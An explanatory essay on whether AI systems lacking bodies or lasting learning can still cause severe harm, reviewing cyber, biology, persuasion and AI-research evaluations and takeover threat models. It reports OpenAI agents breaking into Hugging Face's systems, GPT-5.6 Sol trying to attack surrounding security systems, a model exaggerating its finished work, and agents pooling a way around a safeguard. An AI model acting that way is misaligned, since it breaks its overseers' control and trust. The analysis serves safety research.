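Sholto Douglas's prediction that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 had not come true by late November. In October, Google's researchers still described deployed models as largely static, and no major developer is known to have released a general model that keeps learning from its users without losing what it knew. Because "satisfying" is vague, Douglas could argue that better notes and longer contexts qualify, but these are substitutes for continual learning.

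Goodhart points out that customers trust a model partly because it behaves the same way from day to day, and that a model that learned from each user would behave differently for each. Companies therefore have a reason to keep weights frozen even if they could safely update them, so the lack of a product that keeps learning doesn't prove that no method works.

chrhenning argues that nobody can forecast when continual learning will arrive, because models score zero on long-term memory storage and a zero gives no trend to extend. That is too pessimistic about measurement, since a fall of 11% in place of 89% is the sort of gradual progress that researchers can track. Forecasters still don't know how such figures translate into a system that gets better at a job for two years. Khoja's forecast of when a public model will nearly meet the full definition of AGI depends largely on that unknown.

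## Whether dangerous capability depends on these features

People sometimes infer that AI systems can't be very dangerous because they lack something human minds have. Yann LeCun came close to this in 2024, when he wrote that before anyone urgently works out how to control AI much smarter than people, someone should have a hint of how to design a system smarter than a house cat. Spelled out, the inference has three premises:

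1. Causing severe harm requires general intelligence.
2. General intelligence requires a certain feature, such as a body or lasting learning.
3. Present AI systems lack that feature.

The dispute over the four biological features is about the second premise, but the first premise is the weakest. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, though a virus has no senses or brain. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread through company networks and did about $10 billion of damage by following prewritten instructions.

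A defender of the inference can agree that viruses are harmful but reply that the important question is whether an AI system adds much to the harm people can already do. AI developers try to measure roughly this added harm.

### Thresholds based on outcomes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model might contribute to harm on this scale, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and one at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger.

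| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can produce a threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help. |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and using flaws that matter in practice. | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. |
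| AI self-improvement | The model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. |

None of these conditions refers to senses, a body or a brain that changes. Some compare the model with a person, but only by what each gets done. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires lasting learning can therefore accept that a model with frozen weights has crossed a threshold. A missing feature matters only if the model can't produce the outcome without it.

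The companies write these thresholds, judge their own models against them, and can change them. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework. In September, OpenAI still assessed its newest model against the two Critical conditions for cybersecurity.

Tests of current models are better at showing which features an ability doesn't need than which it does. If a model without a body can break into a network, then doing so doesn't require a body. But every model that has done so had also learned a large number of patterns from human writing, so its success can't show whether a model without those patterns would have failed.

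### Attacks on computers

In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack that ends in control of the whole network and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version also finished a second simulated attack that no earlier model had finished.

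The models did this without a body and with frozen weights. The computer under attack replies to each command, and this direct feedback gives the model the kind of grounding that the function view requires, without eyes or hands. The model also doesn't need years of learning if it can finish the job in one session, which fits METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete.

AISI's simulation was easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but was uncertain whether it could attack well-defended ones.

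According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a later model, GPT-6 Astra, found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded in September that Astra was the first of its models to reach the Critical threshold. This partly answers the doubt about well-protected targets, although the assessment was OpenAI's own, and well-protected software is different from an organisation whose staff are watching for intruders.

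Sceptics think developers exaggerate these abilities. One of their arguments, described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests but its release caused no catastrophe. That is a fair reason to doubt that a capable model leads quickly to disaster, but weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because safeguards, defenders and a shortage of determined attackers could each have prevented a catastrophe. GPT-5.5's matching scores suggest that at least two developers had built models with this ability.

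An attack doesn't always need a malicious user either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a simulation to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Any features of a human mind that Sol lacks were therefore not needed for it to attempt these attacks. OpenAI now treats unauthorised action by a model as a separate risk from misuse.

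### Biology

Biological weapons are a better case for the inference, because somebody has to handle cells and liquids. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners do such work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the virus they tried to make was harmless.

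The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models had scored very well on written biology tests, but they made no detectable difference to how many people completed the laboratory tasks.

One explanation is that hands-on skill was still a barrier. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than reading text. That would make sense if people seldom write down the details that physical work depends on.

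That explanation accounts less fully for the results on individual tasks. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55.3% of the people without models and 68.8% of those with them succeeded. Far fewer managed to assemble DNA. For that task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These are mistakes in desk work, which a better model could avoid without any physical abilities.

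The trial was also too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Across all five tasks combined, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models and more practised users might do better.

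Nobody is known to have repeated the trial with 2026 models, so the evidence about these models comes mostly from their developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 classification is partly a precaution, because Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether a model has passed that threshold.

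Anthropic's reasons for the CB-2 judgement are good evidence of which features matter. Expert testers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas and tended to build on a user's weak plan instead of challenging it. They also found that it gave over-optimistic plans and made errors that only an expert would catch. Lack of a body is not among these reasons, and it couldn't be, because the threshold assumes a team with its own staff and equipment.

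The model's poor judgement might still come from a missing feature. A scientist who has watched many experiments fail learns to distrust a tidy plan, and a model with frozen weights has no such history. Anthropic's tests weren't designed to find the cause, but one suggests that written records can partly make up for the missing experience. Models had to predict the properties of RNA sequences and design new ones, and in one version they first read eight reports on earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure with the reports.

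The CB-2 judgement is also less secure than a pass or fail suggests. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* called the same judgement about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* points out that the September judgement depends heavily on tests run by people. Those people didn't always agree, as two of the chemists rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and a third gave it zero out of four.

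### Persuasion

An AI system might also do harm by changing what people believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first, AI models and people tried to win others over to positions on ten UK policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

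In the last experiment, people who had just talked to an AI model or a professional fundraiser could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI model raised it by 21 pence.

The models managed this without a face, a voice or any history with the person, so persuasion by text doesn't require a body or a shared past. But because the human persuaders were also typing to strangers, they lost any advantage they might have had in person, and the results don't show that AI would beat a good door-to-door fundraiser.

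The models' advantage seems to have come from writing more, and faster, than people can. Their replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims. Anyone who asks only what machines lack compared with people will miss dangers of this kind, because machines' large memory and fast writing can matter more here than what they lack.

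Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and it would be hard to get people to type to a machine about politics for that long outside a paid study.

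In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They objected that people in most persuasion experiments have little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. The objection applies to these experiments too, since participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy and could give away at most £1.

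OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which a model would reach if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the reasons for the removal unconvincing. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are far below the old threshold, but they give some support to Mowshowitz's wish to keep measuring persuasion, because a small lasting effect could matter if it reached millions of people before a close election. Anthropic still tests models for persuasion, but it called Mythos 5.1's result on running influence campaigns inconclusive because the targets were simulated people.

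### AI research

AI systems that speed up AI research could be dangerous because new abilities might arrive faster than people can test and control them. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

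Anthropic has nevertheless concluded that its models are below its threshold for automated research. A model would cross that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In the September system card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones, and that the company has not seen AI produce a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

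These findings are compatible. If AI does a share a of the work s times as fast as people and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − a) + a/s]

Suppose the 26% is a share of working time and Claude does that part instantly, so that a/s is zero. The speed-up is then 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. AI would have to do at least half of the work to double the pace, however fast it worked. The true relation is more complicated, since Claude's part isn't instant and cheap labour can make new experiments worthwhile, but this calculation shows why automating a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily speed it up much.

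This kind of research happens mostly on computers, so it hardly requires a body. Lasting learning may matter more here than in a 20-hour attack, because a senior researcher spends years learning which ideas tend to fail. But a lack of lasting learning only loosely explains the faults that Anthropic describes in Mythos 5.1. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, failed to verify important claims and exaggerated how much it had finished. Better training might correct these faults without giving the model any new way to learn.

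Anthropic is also less confident than it used to be. Its most concrete tests of research ability are now too easy for its models, and it reports early signs that progress may be accelerating.

| Domain | Features that the work seems to need | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | A large pattern memory, knowledge from human writing and feedback from the target computers. It doesn't need a body or changing weights. | AISI: first completion of a 32-step simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI: Astra judged Critical. |
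| Biological weapons | The same kind of knowledge, good scientific judgement, and physical skill from people or equipment. | Hong and colleagues: 5.2% of novices succeeded with models and 6.6% without. Anthropic: CB-1 but not CB-2. |
| Persuasion by text | Language, and a large pattern memory with fast recall. It doesn't need a face, a voice or memory of the person. | Hackenburg and colleagues: AI beat elite debaters and fundraisers, but most of the effect faded. |
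| AI research | Knowledge of the field and feedback from experiments, and perhaps lasting learning for full automation. It hardly needs a body. | Anthropic: no sustained doubling of pace and no model close to replacing researchers. |

### Whether the largest harms need general agency

A stronger version of the inference concerns only the largest harms, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems. People would recover from even a terrible cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but not from these. A system that tried to seize power would need electricity, chips and repairs for years, and would have to cope with people trying to stop it. That seems to require a robust ability to act in unfamiliar physical situations, which LeCun thinks language models lack and household robots are still far from having. On this view, systems that aren't fully general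 can do serious damage but can't cause a catastrophe of this kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world. A very capable system has little power until people connect it to things that matter, and they argue that organisations do this slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They also point out that defenders can use the same tools as attackers, for example to find and repair software flaws before anyone exploits them. Their argument doesn't depend on which features a mind needs, so it would still apply if AI systems acquired all four.

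The main reply is that people can supply whatever the AI system is missing. A terrorist group can do the physical work and may lack only expertise. A government has soldiers and factories, and an AI system could add a skilled cyberattack. In AISI's test, people supplied the goal and the way into the network, and the model did the rest. Helpers may not know what they are helping with, since someone can pay a contractor to do one harmless-looking step. OpenAI is studying whether models could carry out long plans of this sort on their own, including plans that require deceiving people.

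This reply is right about some harms, but Hong and colleagues' trial gives reason to apply it cautiously. The novices could do the physical work and had help from knowledgeable models, yet they usually failed. Human helpers can also refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. Suppose each helper has a 90% chance of doing their part and keeping quiet, independently of the others. A plan then has a 90% chance of working if it needs one helper, about 35% if it needs ten, and about 0.5% if it needs fifty. The reply is therefore strongest for a cyberattack, which may need only one person, and weakest for a takeover that needs thousands of people to cooperate knowingly.

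A takeover might not need willing helpers, however, if people had already put AI systems in charge of power grids, factories and weapons for ordinary commercial or military reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies and governments to hand over such control slowly. If they are wrong, a system without a body could still do enormous damage with the machines people had connected it to.

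## What would change if AI systems gained the missing features

Some of the gaps between AI systems and animals make the systems safer, though nobody designed them to. A model that can't build up skill over months starts each attack without experience from earlier ones, and a model without hands needs a person or a machine to do its physical work. Developers are trying to close these gaps because customers would pay for assistants that learn and robots that can clear a table. Current models already have a great deal of pattern memory, so it isn't one of the gaps.

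### Tests of a system that keeps learning

A safety test result applies to the system that testers examined. While a model's weights stay frozen, the result keeps most of its value, because customers in June are using the same model that testers had in January. If a system keeps learning, it may change so much that the result no longer applies. Suppose a developer tests a frozen version and a learning version of a model for the ability to break into a company's network, and plans to repeat the test after six months. The learning version could gain that ability before the second test.

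| Time | Version with frozen weights | Version that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| January | It fails the test, and the developer releases it. | It fails the test, and the developer releases it. |
| February | The weights are the same, so the January result still applies. | After a month of repairing customers' networks, it is slightly better at finding flaws. |
| April | The January result still applies. | It could now pass the test, but nobody runs it. |
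| July | It fails again. | It passes, three months after gaining the ability. |

If a system gains an ability at a random moment between two tests, it will on average have had that ability for half the interval before anyone finds out. That is three months for tests six months apart and three and a half days for weekly tests. Byrnes adds in *Foom & Doom 1* that the kind of system he expects might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. If he is right, testers would need to find out what a system could learn, which is much harder than finding out what it can do now.

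Learning could also weaken a model's safeguards. Transformer points out that if a model updated its weights after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training. Something like this happened in 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Learning was only part of the problem, because Tay would also repeat whatever users told it to, which produced some of the messages.

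Frozen weights don't make a test result permanent either. A model's notes, tools and instructions can change after the test, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the surrounding software can matter. But notes in plain language are easier to check than weights. An auditor can read and delete a line saying that the finance server still accepts old passwords, but nobody can reliably find the same lesson in small changes to billions of weights. The file is therefore safer, even if it does the same job as a change in the weights, as the function view allows.

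Developers could repeat the tests after a set amount of learning instead of on set dates, and hold back each update until it passes. Cursor's frequent retraining shows that a company can collect experience continuously and still release what the model has learned in batches. The US Food and Drug Administration approves some changes to AI medical devices in advance, provided the maker specifies what will change and how it will test the result. That approach suits a program that reads scans, but nobody could list in advance everything a general assistant might learn.

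Repeated testing also gets harder if each customer's copy learns separately. If 10 copies out of 10,000 have picked up a dangerous skill, testers who examine 100 copies at random have about a 10% chance of picking any of those 10.

A log of updates would help investigators work out when a system changed and which experience changed it, but only once somebody suspected a problem. The developer could then restore an earlier set of weights. This would remove everything the system had learned since, including useful lessons, and it couldn't undo the system's actions or recover copies made elsewhere. These measures could work fairly well for a system that learns slowly on one company's computers, but they would do little for a model whose weights anyone can download, because its users can already retrain it after the developer's tests.

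### Correcting a system through experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect agents that learn from their own experience to be riskier in some ways and safer in others. An agent that pursues a goal on its own for months gives people fewer chances to step in. If it also stops imitating human reasoning, people may find its thinking harder to follow.

Silver and Sutton argue that a learning agent could adjust when its hardware fails or a pandemic changes how people live, whereas a fixed system can't. The agent might also notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change what it does. But an agent can recognise distress without being motivated to relieve it. If it learns that complaints lower its reward, it could fix whatever people are complaining about or make it harder to complain.

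Much therefore depends on the reward, which Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting at two levels. Suppose a user asks for help getting fitter. At the lower level, the agent learns to raise a score that a neural network calculates from signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps. At the upper level, the user's satisfaction changes how the network calculates the score. They argue that signs of human concern could likewise change the reward of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine, which values only paperclips, before it used up the Earth's resources making them. They compare this to people revising one another's goals when they see someone gaming the system, and admit that the method doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

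Feedback is a sensible way to correct mistakes that people notice and can reverse. For example, a fitness assistant that tells its user to train through an injury will soon get bad feedback. Feedback is much less useful against a mistake that nobody can reverse, or one that the agent has learned to hide, because the correction comes only after someone has seen the harm.

Silver and Sutton also think the physical world may slow AI self-improvement. A new drug needs real trials, for example, however quickly an AI system designs it. This limit would have little effect on work that a computer can check. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program they use as an example, started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. Attacks on software and many experiments in AI research also give quick feedback.

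### When one copy's discovery reaches the rest

If AI systems could retain what they learn, copies of a model could pool that learning through their weights, as Hinton describes, and every copy would keep what one of them had found. Even copies with frozen weights can share text. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during the July incident at Hugging Face.

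Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a way around a safeguard on any given day. The chance that at least one of them discovers it that day is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 = about 63%

Sharing doesn't change this figure, but it changes how many agents can use the discovery. If the agents can't communicate, an average of one will have found the trick by the end of the day. If the developer combines their lessons every night, all 1,000 may be able to use it the next morning. The safeguard then has to withstand the luckiest agent in the group. An evaluator who watches a single agent for a day will almost certainly see nothing wrong.

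Ordinary mistakes could spread in the same way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to fix many of the crashed computers by hand. Software companies reduce this risk by sending an update to a small group first and waiting. An AI developer could do the same with new lessons, although this would give up some of the speed that makes sharing attractive.

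Shared learning also has a safety advantage. A developer who finds a dangerous lesson in the shared weights can restore an earlier version on every copy it runs, whereas nobody can make a group of people forget something. The developer can also monitor or close the channel through which agents share lessons, but neither helps if the agents can communicate in another way that the developer doesn't know about.

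### Learning from little data and computing power

Byrnes thinks the most dangerous change would be a large gain in learning efficiency. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain shows that a fairly simple learning algorithm can produce general intelligence from one lifetime's experience.
2. Language models lack this algorithm, and adding to them won't make them generally intelligent.
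3. Once researchers find the algorithm, they could train a system to human level from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card.
4. Between 0 and 30 person-years of research would then separate the first impressive system from one far more capable than people.
5. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could therefore build such a system, and governments that monitored only large data centres would miss most of them.

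Byrnes expects the training to need less than a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Byrnes thinks researchers would probably use something like ten H100 chips, which could do that many operations in about 23 days at full speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, 500 times what those chips would do in 23 days. The European Commission can also apply these rules to smaller models, but only if it knows they exist.

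The computing estimate is a guess based on Byrnes's view of what the brain does, and he doesn't defend it in that essay. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not to be enough, would perform nearly 10²⁴ in 30 years. That is almost 50 times Byrnes's figure but only a tenth of the European threshold. His conclusion about regulation could therefore hold even if his estimate is much too low.

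Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long forecast of AI progress for Open Philanthropy in 2020, gave little weight to the idea that the computation a brain does in one lifetime would be enough for training. One of her reasons was that this would probably require artificial networks much more efficient than the brains natural selection found, which she saw no strong reason to expect. Byrnes reports this reason in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, where he disputes her view. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the relation between computation and performance in today's networks doesn't apply to a very different algorithm. That is true, but it also means today's networks can't provide evidence for his estimate.

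An objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* matters more for regulation. The commenter argues that the first versions of a new method are usually inefficient, so companies would run them on very large clusters. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a large cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. If an early version needed 1,000 times as much computation as Byrnes expects, training it would take as much as training GPT-4 did and would cross the European threshold.

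Scott Alexander gives another reason to expect large companies to be involved. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT mostly because companies had to scale up, and they have now done so. A leading company that bet on a new method could quickly provide enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain with it.

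Byrnes answers that language models could already do anything early versions did, and do it better, so nobody would pay to run early versions on a large cluster. He thinks most of the research happens before the method looks useful. Another commenter doubts that the brain's algorithm could be of so little use until it was nearly complete, because evolution works in small steps and each step has to be useful. A third replies that engineers who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until they added the last piece, even though the engine's inventors had improved it gradually.

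The steam engine shows that Byrnes's sudden jump is possible, but the history of AI supports him less. The critic says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet that core took many years of research to develop. The critic also estimates that DeepMind's Go programs needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best players. A company with a large data centre could supply that quickly, but a hobbyist with one graphics card could not.

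Nobody knows when researchers might find such a method. Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In its simplest form:

chance of a new breakthrough within t years = t ÷ (t + years since the last one)

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so a simple rule based only on that date puts the chance of an equally important advance within three years at 3 ÷ (9 + 3), or 25%. The rule uses no information about AI research, so it is best treated as a reason not to assume that a new method must be decades away.

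Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in training over the last few years, and thinks developers have mostly given them broader and better data. If he is right, present progress isn't gradually closing the gap in sample efficiency. That isn't reassuring if a sudden discovery closes the gap, as Byrnes expects, because such a discovery could follow a period of slow progress.

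If Byrnes's critics are right, a large company would build the first system with the missing features, so controls on large training runs would probably catch it. These controls would become less useful as later versions needed less computation. Byrnes calls it only marginally helpful for governments to know where the large data centres are and what they are running. He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who want to replace them, and he considers those researchers' work more dangerous.

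### Whether a body would bring restraint

A system that could control robots as well as people control their hands would need fewer human helpers, so people would lose some of the protection they get from its dependence on them. Some neuroscientists nevertheless think a sense of having a body would make AI safer.

Akila Kadambi and colleagues at the University of Southern California, UCLA and Google DeepMind made this argument in the journal Neuron in April 2026. They focus on "internal embodiment", the signals a brain uses to monitor and regulate its body. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, quotes Kadambi as saying that today's AI systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives". She thinks an animal's need to keep its internal state stable and estimate risks to itself and its group naturally limits what it does.

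Kadambi and colleagues propose simulating the role that internal states play, rather than copying human biology, so that a system in an unfamiliar situation would ask for more information instead of guessing. They also expect such mechanisms to make the system favour empathic behaviour over risky, antisocial behaviour.

The claim about caution is plausible, since a system that is penalized for wrong guesses has a reason to check them. But engineers could impose that penalty without simulating a body. The claim about empathy needs more support, because a creature can protect itself without caring about others. A starving animal may take food from its neighbours. Similarly, a system that had to maintain its own energy supply might have a new reason to resist people trying to switch it off.

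People born unable to feel pain provide one test of what a missing bodily signal changes. In a 2006 study by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues, they recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else did, but tended to underestimate how painful an injury was when they couldn't see the victim's reaction. Feeling pain therefore seems to help people judge how severe it is in others, but they can recognise it without having felt it.

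People with psychopathy, by contrast, have ordinary senses and can feel pain, yet they often show little guilt or concern for others. In some studies, their bodies reacted less than other people's to signs of distress. This gives Kadambi and colleagues some support, because internal signals may contribute to concern for others. But the important signal would be a response to someone else's suffering, which having a body doesn't guarantee.

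Chimpanzees and bonobos have similar bodies, senses and brains, and both learn from others throughout life. In 2014, Michael Wilson and colleagues compiled five decades of observations and counted 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees in 18 communities, and one suspected killing by bonobos in four. Researchers had watched chimpanzees for longer, but the extra time was far too short to explain the difference. Animals can therefore share all four features and still differ greatly in how often they kill.

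Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that social learning could supply some of the restraint. People learn norms and values by living with others, and robots that learned through continuous interaction with people might represent the world, including its moral rules, more as people do. Pezzulo and colleagues also ask whether developers can add care for others late in a system's development or must build it in from the start. They note that in humans such care is grounded in the systems that handle emotion and bodily signals. They report no experiment that tests social training.

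Learning norms from others makes a learner more like its teachers, whether their norms are good or bad. European gentlemen once learned that honour could require them to fight a duel, and Tay learned from people who wanted it to be offensive. Agents can also pass on bad habits to one another, as GPT-4o agents did when they became increasingly selfish in Vallinder and Hughes's study.

Language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about human norms, so lack of knowledge is probably not the main obstacle. The harder problem is getting a system to follow those norms when breaking them would help it reach its goal. To test whether internal penalties or social training solve this, researchers would have to put a system in a situation where it could benefit by harming someone, would lose nothing by doing so, and had no sign that anyone was watching.
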